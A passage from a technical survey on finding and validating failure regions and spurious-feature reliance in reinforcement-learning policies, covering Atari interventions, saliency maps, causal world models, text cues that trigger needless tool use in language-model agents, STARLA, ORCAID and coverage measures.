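Blüml and colleagues broke the correlation by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moves towards the agent. Their code reads the ball's direction from the memory cell that holds its horizontal speed, then overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value. It does not alter the ball, the agent's paddle or the scoring. The opponent also becomes easier to beat, because it only starts moving again once the agent has returned the ball.

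PPO fell from 18 to −15, going from winning nearly every point to losing most of them. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap. Two other PPO agents, which received images showing only the objects and no background, fell from 18 and 19 to 12. A policy can therefore still win with the paddle frozen if it locates the ball in some other way, as some trained policies do.

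Hiding the opponent completely also breaks this correlation. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) shows a PPO agent that picks the correct move in a normal game state but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. One state is only an illustration, but agreement between the two interventions is useful because freezing the paddle and hiding it are unlikely to have the same side effects.

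A drop does not always identify the feature this clearly. HackAtari has two versions of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, in which all the cars stand still. In the version that stops them at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. In the other version, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35, so each algorithm fails on a different version even though neither has moving traffic. An agent that has learned to wait for a car to pass might wait forever in front of a parked one, which would explain some of this. Finding out what each agent is responding to would take further tests, for example with a single parked car in different lanes.

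### Why importance maps hide the shortcut

An importance map (also called a saliency map) colours the parts of an image that most influence a network's choice. It can miss a spurious feature that altering the game would reveal. In Pong, the map of a PPO agent highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would hope to see from a good player.

In Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the maps highlight the opponent's paddle for both a strong Pong agent and the agent with the shortcut. The strong agent uses the paddle's position to aim the ball where the opponent is unlikely to reach it, while the agent with the shortcut uses it to guess where the ball is. The maps don't distinguish these two uses, but freezing the paddle would hurt only an agent that uses it to find the ball.

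The maps have other weaknesses. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that they are sensitive to the size, colour and edges of objects, and that different methods can produce different maps for the same network. People also usually explain the agent's strategy after looking at only a few frames. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Atrey and others, which found that researchers had tested only 7 per cent of such claims by experiment.

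Adding up the importance of all the pixels that belong to an object, and averaging over a fixed set of images, is meant to make saliency maps more reliable. This gives one number per object, which a tester can follow through training or compare between agents. In Pong, for example, if the importance of the opponent's paddle rises while that of the ball falls, it is worth testing whether the policy relies on the paddle. These numbers cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, so the method combines them with tests of behaviour.

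### Proposing which feature to break

To run the controlled test, a tester must first suspect a particular feature. In Pong, somebody had to notice that the opponent follows the ball. In an unfamiliar task, the tester needs a way to list the features that correlate with the right action but don't determine it.

One source of candidates is a causal world model, which describes what makes each variable in the environment change. Dillies and colleagues built a tool called COMET that learns such a model from a game's memory. It works as follows:

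1. Record a game, including the images, the actions and the contents of memory at every step.
2. Detect the objects in the images and find a formula that links each of their properties to a memory cell, such as "the ball's height is cell i minus 14".
3. Find a formula for how each of these cells changes from one step to the next, such as "cell i increases by the value of cell j".
4. Add any new cells that appear in these formulas to the list and repeat until no new ones turn up.
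5. Ask a language model to name the cells, for instance "vertical speed of the ball" for cell j.

A tester can use statements in such a model, like "the opponent's paddle follows the ball", to identify potentially misleading features. Here the paddle's movement is an effect of the ball's movement, so the paddle could mislead a policy if it stopped following the ball.

But COMET got this relationship wrong. From about 8,000 steps of human play, it inferred that the opponent's paddle takes its speed from the ball. (The paper at one point calls this the player's speed, but its explanation concerns the opponent.) In fact, the paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The two speeds match in the vast majority of steps, and the regression is biased toward simple formulas, so it returned the simpler, incorrect one. In Freeway, COMET made the cars' movement depend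 on a cell that only marks the end of the game. When the researchers changed that cell by hand, the cars kept moving at the same speed.

COMET is meant to protect agents from spurious correlations, but it learned one from the same kind of data that agents learn from, and for much the same reason. Dillies and colleagues plan to let COMET intervene, for example by changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's speed also changes, but the published version learns only from recorded play. They demonstrate it on two games, and it needs access to the simulator's internal memory. Even a perfect model would describe the game and not the policy, so each candidate would still need the controlled test.

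Masking part of the image is an easier way to get candidates. Li and colleagues instead use masks to study agents that learn from another agent's recorded play. In their version of Pong, the demonstrator observes the whole screen, while a mask hides the opponent and the score from the learner. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. Centre shots therefore nearly always win the point in the recordings, but the learner cannot observe the opponent's position, which explains why.

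The learner's estimate can be far too high. Suppose a centre shot wins 90 per cent of points when the opponent is in a corner and 20 per cent otherwise, and the opponent is in a corner 30 per cent of the time. The recorded play contains centre shots only when the opponent is in a corner, so the learner estimates that they win 90 per cent of points. If it always played to the centre, it would win 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 per cent.

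If the policy learned from recorded play, a tester should consider as a possible cause anything the demonstrator could see and the policy cannot. An importance map cannot highlight such a feature because it is not in the policy's input, but the tester can still set it in the simulator. If the policy sees everything, the tester can mask one object at a time and note which masks change its actions. This is only a rough first pass, since the network was not trained on masked inputs. In Pong, masking would have identified the opponent's paddle, along with every object the agent uses legitimately.

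### A text cue that triggers the wrong tool

Controlled tests are easier to run on language-model agents, because a tester can add a phrase to a question without changing anything else. One example is the agent in *Spurious Tool Use* that ran a needless web search after seeing a pair of answer tags. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added a text cue to all of the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems.

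They then gave the agent mathematics problems in two versions that differed only in the cue. The strength of the shortcut is the share of searches with the cue minus the share without it:

ΔSearch = P(search | problem, cue) − P(search | problem)

The control policy was an agent trained without any cue and given the same test. The table gives the results in percentage points for problems from DeepMath, which supplied the training problems, and GSM8K, which was not used in training. The last column gives the difference in differences.

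| Cue | Problems | ΔSearch, trained with the cue | ΔSearch, trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line imitating a web-index source | DeepMath | 19.9 | −0.3 | 20.2 |
| | GSM8K | 39.2 | 1.4 | 37.8 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 7.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| | GSM8K | 20.1 | 1.4 | 18.7 |
| Instruction to use answer tags | DeepMath | 21.7 | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| | GSM8K | 9.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The control removes little here, but it matters elsewhere in the study. On one set of factual questions, an agent trained without any cue ran code 11.1 per cent of the time when a question had a code-like header and 5.8 per cent when it did not. Since a cue can shift behaviour by about 5 points without any spurious training, the 6.7-point shift for the reference tag on DeepMath is not very convincing, but the 37.8-point shift for the web-index line is. Each agent also comes from a single training run,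 so the variation between runs is unknown.

*Spurious Tool Use* reports no value for its worst-group gap (the error in the worst group minus the average error), but its results suggest why the gap could mislead. On DeepMath, the web-index line raised the search rate from 2.7 to 22.6 per cent, but accuracy barely changed (54.0 per cent without the cue, 53.4 with it). The agent can run a needless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A test based on final answers would have missed this shortcut, as would the measure H, which compares returns. The final-answer test would probably have caught the effect of the answer tags on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent. Where possible, a tester should record the agent's decision as well as the outcome.

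The researchers also looked at when the shortcut forms. Code-like cues on the mathematics problems produced no comparable habit of running code on factual questions. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy in mathematics stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. When they put the code-like cues on the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue seems to matter too. The role of competence is less certain, because the study compares only two tasks, which differ in the tool as well as in how well the agent learned them.

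The strength of the correlation made a large difference. With the answer tags, ΔSearch on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the questions with the cue were factual, about 12 when 90 or 80 per cent were, and at most 2.1 at 70 per cent and below. The threshold is estimated from one run per level and may well differ for other agents. Still, a tester with many features to check has good reason to start with those most strongly correlated with the right action in training.

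### How the test can mislead

An intervention can create a state that the environment would never produce. If a tester moves the car ahead into the cell that the agent occupies, the resulting crash isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy. Comparison with a control policy can identify states in which no policy could succeed, but not states in which the tested policy fails but which it will never meet. A state can be unfamiliar without being impossible. For example, a car running a red light may never have occurred in training, but it happens on real roads, and the test exists to find such cases. The tester should write down beforehand which combinations could occur in use, and run the simulator for a few steps after the change to check whether the state is consistent.

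The opposite error is an intervention that has no effect on the game. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the game ignores changes to one of them and overwrites it at the next step, so only changes to the other affect the paddle. A tester who edited the wrong cell would see no drop in score and might conclude that the agent does not rely on the opponent. Each run's log should therefore record the value that the feature actually took.

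**Cues that back each other up.** Suppose a second car waits in the next lane and also obeys the light, and the policy drives off only when both cars move. If the tester makes one of them run the red light, the other stays put and the policy waits. Tested separately, each car looks harmless. The failure appears only when both run the light:

| Cars made to run the red light | Tested policy | Control policy |
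|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% |
| Car ahead | 96% | 96% |
| Car in the next lane | 95% | 96% |
| Both | 25% | 94% |

These numbers are again invented. The separate tests give differences of 1 and 2 points, which are well within the range expected by chance, and the joint test gives a difference of 70 points.

Testing every pair of 20 features takes 190 comparisons. Breaking all the suspected correlations at once is a faster way to start. If the policy still does as well as the control, the tester can usually stop. If it does worse, the tester can restore half of the correlations and repeat the test to narrow down the set. This method needs a control policy that can do the task without using any of the suspected features, and such a policy may not exist when the list is long.

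When there is nothing to find, a test at the usual 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and 20 independent tests give at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With the standard error of 5 points from the first example, a difference must be about 10 points to be significant in a single test. The threshold rises to about 15 points with 20 tests and about 18 with 190.

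The main tables of Blüml and colleagues contain about 180 comparisons between an original game and a variation for the pixel-based agents, each with separate 95 per cent intervals for the two scores. Correcting for multiple comparisons would matter little for the largest drops, such as one PPO agent's fall from 391 to 4. Smaller drops need more care. When the shields in Space Invaders are moved by three pixels, PPO's interval goes from 1,179–1,668 to 919–1,385. These intervals overlap, and a few results like this would occur by chance among so many comparisons.

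Testing in two stages takes far fewer runs. Suppose there are 20 suspected features, each with its own control policy. At 100 runs per cell, the full experiment takes 6,100 runs, because the tested policy needs 21 conditions and each control needs two. Screening all the features with 25 runs per cell, then retesting the three with the largest differences using 100 new runs per cell, takes 2,525. The second stage has to correct for only three tests, which sets the significance threshold at about 12 points. It needs new runs because chance partly determines which features show the largest differences in a small sample. However, the standard error in the first stage is twice as large, about 10 points, so the screening can easily miss a weak dependence.

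## Describing the failing states as a region and checking the description

A controlled test can tie some failures to a feature, but the tester still has only a list of failed episodes. To turn the list into a region, the tester must find the state in each episode where the policy went wrong, write a description that covers those states and few others, and test it on new episodes. Gajcin and Dusparic did this by judgement.

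### Tracing an episode back to a decision

A search records where an episode began and how it ended, and the wrong decision lies somewhere in between. If the simulator can restore saved states, the tester can find that decision by handing control to a comparison policy at different points. Nishiyama and colleagues did something similar when they rewound collisions by two seconds, but a fixed rewind only establishes whether the crash was still avoidable at that moment. A fuller version works like this:

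1. Save the simulator's state at every step of the failed episode.
2. Restore one of these states, let the comparison policy finish the episode, and repeat with fresh randomness to get a pass rate.
3. Find the last step from which the comparison policy usually passes.
4. Restore that state again, let the tested policy take its own action, and hand over immediately afterwards. Repeat this with fresh randomness too.

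The fourth step checks whether the policy's decision or chance caused the failure. Suppose a car that needs several steps to brake hits another vehicle at step 40. The comparison policy avoids a crash in 19 of 20 runs if it takes over at step 31, but in only one of 20 if it takes over at step 32. In another 20 runs, the tested policy repeats its action at step 31 and the comparison policy then takes over. If only two of these runs avoid a crash, that action caused the original crash. If 18 do, the action was sound and something unlikely happened next, such as sudden braking by the other car.

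In a deterministic simulator, if an episode can still be saved at one step, it can also be saved at every earlier step, because a policy could repeat the recorded actions up to that point. The tester can therefore keep halving the interval instead of trying every step, which takes about eight takeover points for a 200-step episode. But a trained comparison policy may fail from an early state and pass from a later one, so checking a few neighbouring steps is also worthwhile.

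The last chance to avoid a failure may come well after the first mistake. A car that drifts for ten steps before leaving the road should have steered back at the first step, but can perhaps be saved until the ninth. If the pass rate falls gradually, the region should start where it begins to fall. If the policy has a memory, the tester must save its contents too, and the description may need to include something the agent saw earlier, like the coloured signal in the mazes of Suau and colleagues.

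The description also needs passing decisions for contrast, and they should come from comparable moments. If the failing examples all come from the traffic light and the passing ones from random points along the road, a learning algorithm will probably return "the agent is at a traffic light".

### Precision, recall and the choice of conditions

Suppose the tester runs the policy in 1,000 fresh episodes of the traffic task (the numbers here are invented). In the simulator, the car ahead sometimes breaks the law. The policy mostly copies that car, and 50 episodes fail. Each episode contains one decision at the light, and a rule covers the episode if it matches the state in which the policy makes that decision.

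| Light | Car ahead | Episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | moving | 40 | 36 |
| Red | stopped | 460 | 4 |
| Green | moving | 480 | 2 |
| Green | stopped | 20 | 8 |

The rule "light red and car ahead moving" covers 40 episodes, of which 36 fail. Its precision, the share of covered episodes that fail, is 36/40 = 0.90. Its recall, the share of all failures that it covers, is 36/50 = 0.72. Its lift, the failure rate inside the region divided by the failure rate in the whole sample, is 0.90/0.05 = 18.

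| Rule | Episodes covered | Failures covered | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light red | 500 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Car ahead moving | 520 | 38 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| Light red and car ahead moving | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 18 |
| The same, and car ahead directly in front | 30 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 19 |
| Light red and car moving, or light green and car stopped | 60 | 44 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 15 |

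Dropping either condition from the rule captures a few more failures but also hundreds of harmless episodes. Adding the condition "directly in front" raises the precision, but seven of the ten episodes it removes are failures, so the narrower rule is worse for anyone who wants to know where the policy is unsafe.

The last rule has the highest recall but joins two situations that probably have different causes. Copying the car ahead explains why the policy runs a red light but not why it would hit a stopped car at a green one. The second situation should be a separate region with its own causal test.

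These figures are uncertain. With 40 covered episodes, the 95 per cent interval for the precision runs from about 0.77 to 0.96, and the interval for the recall runs from 0.58 to 0.83. If the tester compares many rules on the same 1,000 episodes and keeps the best, the precision measured on those episodes will tend to be too high, so the tester needs to check that rule on another fresh sample.

Collecting that sample takes many episodes when the states are rare. If the car ahead runs the light once in 1,000 episodes, meeting 40 such cases takes about 40,000 episodes. The tester can save time by starting episodes inside the region, which gives the precision for those starting states. Measuring recall still requires a sample drawn without regard to the rule, because recall depends on the failures outside the region.

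### Clusters and decision trees

Clustering groups the failing states by similarity. The common k-means method assigns each state to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. It suits failures that form compact blocks but handles isolated points badly, because each one either joins a distant group or needs its own centre.

The choice of distance can also hide a spurious feature. Suppose a state has ten features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the light's colour is one of them. Two states that differ only in colour are 1 apart, which is closer than two states of the same colour that differ by 0.4 in each of the other nine features, since those are √(9 × 0.16) = 1.2 apart. A state with a red light may therefore end up in the same cluster as one with a green light. Clustering only the failures also ignores any passing states in the same region.

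A decision tree splits failing and passing states with one condition at a time, such as "speed above 3", so each branch ends in a box that a tester can read as a rule. Tree-building algorithms commonly choose splits that reduce the Gini impurity, which is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² for a group in which a share p fails. The impurity is 0 if all states in the group have the same outcome.

Failures caused by a broken correlation are hard for this procedure because they depend on a combination of features. In the example, the impurity before any split is 0.095. Splitting by the light's colour lowers it by only 2 per cent and splitting by the other car's movement by about 1 per cent, but splitting by both lowers it by 70 per cent. An algorithm that requires a clear gain from every split would stop before finding the rule. The tester can avoid this by growing the tree first and pruning it later, or by including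 pairs of features as single conditions.

Pruning has its own risk, as Ringer and Tokic (2026) found in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They converted neural policies into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. One of their methods stops splitting a group once its impurity falls below a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, it would treat all 1,000 traffic episodes as one group and return no rule.

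Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method removes the branches that the policy uses least, measures the reward again and undoes a cut if the reward has dropped too far. They added the reward check because some rarely used branches are crucial to the reward. But the check will miss the loss of a branch that matters in one episode out of a thousand, because such rare failures barely change the average return. When pruning a tree that describes failures, the tester should instead check how each cut changes the tree's precision and recall.

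Keeping the whole series of pruned trees also makes sense. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the average reward was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. Rewards varied a lot between episodes, so the exact order is uncertain, but a tester who stopped at the first large drop would have missed a much simpler tree that did fairly well.

### STARLA's abstract states

STARLA groups states by how the policy values its actions. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) present it in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

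⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 5, a state with action values 12 and 7 falls into the same group as one with 14 and 9, but one with 16 and 9 does not. The method needs a fixed list of actions and a deterministic policy.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect episodes of the finished policy from random starts, and add some from its training, with later episodes more likely to be chosen.
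2. Encode each episode as a row of ones and zeros that records which abstract states it visited.
3. Train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether an episode contains a failure.
4. Breed new episodes with a genetic algorithm. It cuts two episodes at states from the same abstract state and swaps their endings. Occasionally it changes a state slightly, for instance by tilting the pole, and runs the policy from there.
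5. Run the resulting episodes and keep the failures that the policy can reproduce.
6. Train a decision tree to separate these failures from passing episodes, and read the rules off its branches.

The genetic algorithm searches for episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure or a small gap between the probabilities of the policy's two most likely actions. It keeps episodes that score well on any one of these criteria, so it can find failures even in episodes with a high reward.

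Zolfagharian and colleagues tested DQN agents on Cart Pole and a version of Mountain Car. A Cart Pole episode failed if the cart left the track, and a Mountain Car episode failed if the car crossed the left edge. Prediction accuracy depended heavily on how coarsely the states were grouped into abstract states, with a larger d giving a coarser grouping. In Cart Pole, d = 1 reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 abstract states and gave an accuracy of 97 per cent. With d = 0.005, there were 195,073 abstract states and the accuracy was 63 per cent, slightly worse than predicting that every episode passes. With d = 100, only four abstract states remained and the accuracy was 77 per cent. In Mountain Car, 93 abstract states were enough for 99 per cent accuracy.

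The table compares the average number of failures STARLA found with the number from random testing. The budget either excludes or includes the 1,500 random episodes STARLA needs at the start.

| Task and budget | Episodes run | STARLA | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, initial episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole, initial episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, initial episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
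| Mountain Car, initial episodes counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA's lead is between 11 and 32 per cent. Random testing already made the Cart Pole agent fail in a third of its episodes, partly because the standard reward does not penalize leaving the track. These results therefore provide little evidence about STARLA's value for policies that rarely fail, such as the agents Lin and colleagues tested, which failed in about 0.2 per cent of random tests.

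In Mountain Car, only 16 per cent of the episodes that STARLA ran were confirmed failures, despite the classifier's 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary episodes. The search also selects episodes for low reward or uncertainty, and the policy would never follow some of the spliced episodes.

#### The rules it learned

On their own data, the decision trees had a median precision of 98.75 per cent and a median recall of 98.9 per cent in Cart Pole, compared with 96.25 and 93 per cent in Mountain Car. One Cart Pole rule predicts failure if an episode visits abstract states 12 and 23 but never 5.

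To interpret the groups, Zolfagharian and colleagues looked up the original states behind each one. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. In group 5, the cart is further from the edge and the pole is nearly upright. They explain that in groups 12 and 23 the agent can save the pole only by pushing the cart to the right, which takes the cart over the edge.

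The rule therefore identifies the moment when the failure is almost complete. The decision that needs correcting must have come earlier, while the cart still had room. A tester could find it by rewinding these episodes as described above. The test oracle counts a fallen pole as normal, so a comparison policy could pass by dropping the pole. The policy should therefore also have to keep the pole up for a reasonable time.

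The encoding contributes to this problem because it covers the whole episode, including its end, so a classifier can score well by detecting that the cart has reached the edge. To give a warning or describe what went wrong, the tester should use only the states up to the decision.

The abstraction is also poorly suited to finding causal confusion. When the car ahead moves, a copying policy that ignores the light assigns each action the same value at red as at green. Both situations therefore fall into one abstract state for every d, and no condition on that state can separate the failures from the successes. The tree may find another clue, such as that an episode ending in a violation never reaches the cell next to the goal, but this only identifies the failure after it has happened. Rules over the original features preserve the distinction between red and green.

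#### Accuracy on balanced data

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested the trees on equal numbers of failing and passing episodes. Precision depends on that balance. If a rule has precision p and recall r on balanced data, it wrongly covers a share f = r(1 − p)/p of the passing episodes. Where a share b of all episodes fails, its precision becomes

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to the median figures, assuming that r and f stay the same on fresh runs.

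| Share of episodes that fail | Precision, Cart Pole | Precision, Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced data) | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 11% |

At the failure rates of the agents in the study, precision would be about 97 and 80 per cent, but for a policy that fails in one episode out of 200, most warnings would be false.

Also, the search produced the failures and random runs produced the passing episodes, so a tree could partly be learning to recognize spliced episodes. Adding passing episodes from the search to the data would help rule this out.

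Some of the failures are open to doubt because the policy may have been acting on a false observation. If the policy departs from a spliced episode when STARLA runs it, STARLA gives the policy the recorded state instead of the real one and discards the episode only if the policy still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that real sensors are also imperfect and that the two states were similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 per cent of such cases in Cart Pole and 99 per cent in Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between features. A motionless cart 0.1 units from the centre and one 2.3 units from it, both with an upright and still pole, have a cosine distance of zero, although the second is about to leave the track. Failures that needed a substituted state should be reported separately.

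### Maps of failure

A rule places every state inside or outside the region, including states nobody has tested. A map can instead give each tested combination of features a value and leave the rest blank. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) draw such maps in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*. They used reinforcement learning to search for failures in image classification, text summarization and image generation, but the same kind of map could describe a policy's failures.

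For the image classifiers, a DQN agent chooses among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation and earns a reward when the classifier mislabels the altered image. A broad search jumps between distant combinations. A local search then takes small steps from a combination the tester picked, with a penalty for each step, to find the smallest change that causes an error. The map marks each combination as failing, working or unvisited, with more confidence for those the agent has visited more often.

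The map takes its values from the search agent's action values, which estimate reward rather than the probability of failure. The reward for a wrong answer given with confidence c is roughly K × ln(c/(1 − c)), where K is a constant, and the reward for a correct answer is −1. A mistake at 90 per cent confidence therefore scores about 2.2K, and one at 30 per cent scores about −0.85K. If K is 2, the mistake at 30 per cent scores −1.7, which is lower than the score for a correct answer. A tester who wants probabilities can score each failure 1 and each pass 0, then average the scores for each combination.

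Sagar and colleagues also ask a person which failures matter. For example, if a vehicle's object detector fails equally in snow and in rain, but the vehicle will drive in a tropical city, the person can ignore the failures in snow. One to four such judgements are enough for their method. Sagar and Senanayake's RoboFail (2024) applies the approach to robot manipulation policies and estimates how likely different conditions are to cause a failure.

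Maps can represent any shape, even isolated points, but a person can read only two or three features at once. With more features, the tester has to choose which slices to look at, or fit a rule to the cells with a high failure rate. The description should still include the blank cells, as in "fails at a red light when the car ahead moves; untested with a lorry ahead".

### ORCAID and regions of behaviour

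*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space by what the policy does, regardless of whether it fails. The method is for continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint. It learns a decision tree whose conditions can combine several features, fits a linear formula for the action in each part, and merges neighbouring parts if a single formula fits both nearly as well.

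Combined conditions would be useful for failure regions too. Suppose a car needs two metres of road to stop for every unit of speed. It fails where the gap is smaller than 2 × speed, which is one condition with a slanted boundary. A tree that tests one feature at a time would need a staircase of boxes to approximate it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found a large difference in practice. For balancing a double pendulum, a model with a size of 146 matched the original policy's reward, while an ordinary tree with a size of 4,147 reached 5 per cent of it. (Size here counts the coefficients and conditions in the model.)

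The regions can also expose a weakness in a policy when the task is symmetric, because what works on one side should work on the other. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a rule learned from the policy, mirror its conditions along one or more features, and force the policy to follow the mirrored rule. If the return rises significantly, the policy was choosing worse actions somewhere in the mirrored region. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, they used a model with only two regions and improved the return in six of nine runs, by up to 5.8 per cent.

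This is direct evidence that better behaviour exists, and it comes with a description of the region and a repair. But the mirrored boundary is derived from the policy's normal behaviour, so it may not match the edge of the weakness. Improving the return by a few per cent also may not correspond to fixing anything that would count as a failure under an oracle. The method leaves out yes-or-no features, such as the colour of a light, because they have no meaningful mirror image.

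The same features cause a problem when the model is learned. ORCAID collects states that the policy visits and adds noise only to the continuous features. If the car ahead always obeys the light in those runs, the policy's response to the light can't be separated from its response to the car. The tree may then contain a plausible rule about the light even if the policy responds only to the car. A tester would have to add the missing combinations by setting these features directly.

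Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also scored how well their rules would help someone trace a failure. Six language models read the rules and rated them from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, including how easy it would be to diagnose a failure. A 5 means a person could trace the failure to a decision in a specific region and work out the cause with moderate effort, and a 1 means they would have to study the whole model. On Mountain Car, ORCAID scored 4.7 and an ordinary decision tree scored 2.2. On Hopper, ORCAID scored 2.7 and Cubist, another rule learner, scored 3.5.

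No judge had to diagnose an actual failure, so the scores measure how easy the rules look. ORCAID was also "Model A" in both comparisons, and the judges may have favoured the first model they read. A better test would plant known faults in several policies, give people the rules and some failed episodes, and measure how often they find the fault. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

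### Checks a region should pass

High precision on fresh episodes shows that the policy often fails in the region. A valid region must also contain avoidable failures with the stated cause, and its boundary should be in the right place. The table lists a test for each requirement.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of violation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final policy fails there | Run it in fresh episodes and recalculate precision and recall | Precision falls far below its value on the original data | *DreamTest*; Zolfagharian and colleagues |
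| The states can occur | Reach them from a permitted start by running the simulator | Failures appear only after the tester forces an impossible state | Zolfagharian and colleagues |
| A better policy would succeed | Run comparison policies from the same states | They fail about as often | Gajcin and Dusparic; Nishiyama and colleagues |
| The stated feature is the cause | Repeat the controlled test inside the region | The policy loses no more than the control policy | Gajcin and Dusparic; *Spurious Tool Use* |
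| The boundary is tight | Compare states just inside and just outside | Failures continue outside, or a large part of the inside is safe | Suggestion |
| The region is stable | Repeat the search with new random seeds | The new regions cover different states | Suggestion |
| A repair works | Change the behaviour inside the region and rerun all episodes | Failures remain, or new ones appear elsewhere | Partly Gajcin and Dusparic; partly Lopez-Miguel and colleagues |

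The works in the last column apply these tests to single failures, episodes or policies, so applying them to a whole region is an extension. The two entries marked as suggestions have no direct precedent in these works. Zolfagharian and colleagues repeated their search 20 times and reported how the accuracy of the trees varied, but not whether the trees described the same states. The requirement that a repair cause no new failures is also added here.

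To test the region's boundary, the tester changes yes-or-no conditions one at a time. In the traffic example, the policy fails in 90 per cent of the episodes in the region. It fails in only 4 of 460 episodes when the car is stopped instead of moving, and in 2 of 480 when the light is green instead of red, so both conditions belong in the rule. For a numerical condition, the tester moves the value outwards in small steps. If the rule is "gap below 2 metres" and the policy fails 90 per cent of the time at 1.9 metres, 85 per cent at 2.5 and 5 per cent at 3, the limit should be closer to 3.

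The states inside the region also need checking. A region with a precision of 0.5 may consist of states from which the policy fails half the time, or of two equal parts, one where it always fails and one where it never does. Repeated runs from the same states show which is the case. If it is the second, the rule that defines the region lacks a condition to separate the two parts.

Two searches can describe the same states with different rules, so the tester should compare which episodes the rules cover in a common sample. If one rule covers 40 episodes, another covers 45 and they share 34, the overlap is 34 divided by the 51 that at least one of them covers, or 0.67. A low overlap may mean that one of the rules is wrong, or that each search found a different real failure region. In the second case, both rules will still predict failure on fresh episodes, and the tester should run more searches.

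The simplest way to repair a failure region is to let a comparison policy take over whenever the agent enters it. Suppose this reduces the failures covered by the rule from 36 to 2 in the same 1,000 starting configurations, while the other failures stay at 14. The total falls from 50 to 16, so the repair has worked. If the other failures instead rise to 45, perhaps because the agent now stops where following cars hit it, the total is 47 and the repair has mostly moved the failures. Sagar and colleagues accept some of this movement because their method also aims to shift failures into unlikely conditions, which is reasonable only if those conditions are unlikely when the agent is used.

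Repairing the failures doesn't confirm what caused them. A comparison policy that handles red lights well will fix the failures when it takes over, whether the original policy was copying the car ahead or had never practised in those states. Retraining needs a wider check than a takeover because it can change the policy's actions in every state. A new failure region can form elsewhere even when the old one passes all its tests, so the tester must repeat the whole search after retraining.

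## Measuring how much of the state space has been covered

Even if a failure region passes every validity check, the policy may have others that no test has reached. To judge whether a search was wide enough, testers measure coverage, the share of a defined space that their tests have examined. A coverage figure is meaningful only if it is clear which space was measured. In the taxi task, Gajcin and Dusparic tested 100 per cent of their critical states but only 4 per cent of the combinations of taxi position and destination in the region they drew.

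### States, features and interventions

A search for spurious features needs one denominator for states, one for features and one for interventions.

The safest way to measure feature coverage is to divide the number of features tested by the number of inputs the policy receives. If a policy has 20 inputs, and the tester suspects five of them and runs a controlled test on three, the test covers 60 per cent of the suspected features but 15 per cent of the inputs, and the policy may rely on an input that nobody suspected. In the taxi task, for example, ReCCoVER's comparison could expose reliance on only two of the five features. A camera image has no natural list of features to count, so the tester can only name the features tested.

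For interventions, the denominator depends on how many features the tester changes at once. Changing t of N features, with M possible values each, gives C(N, t) × M^t interventions per state, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from N. Changing more features at once can reveal cues that can substitute for each other, but with 20 features of ten values each, there are 1.14 million three-feature interventions per state.

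When coverage is measured as a fraction of states, the denominator should include only states that can occur. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional controller for a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. The needle's shaft must always pass through a fixed entry point, which makes many combinations of motor commands impossible. They therefore described each starting position by two angles and a depth, and kept only the values the robot can reach.

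Such a filter can also hide a failure region. If a tester removes "red light, car ahead moving" because the simulator never produces it, the coverage figure rises and the failing states are no longer counted.

### Measures for states

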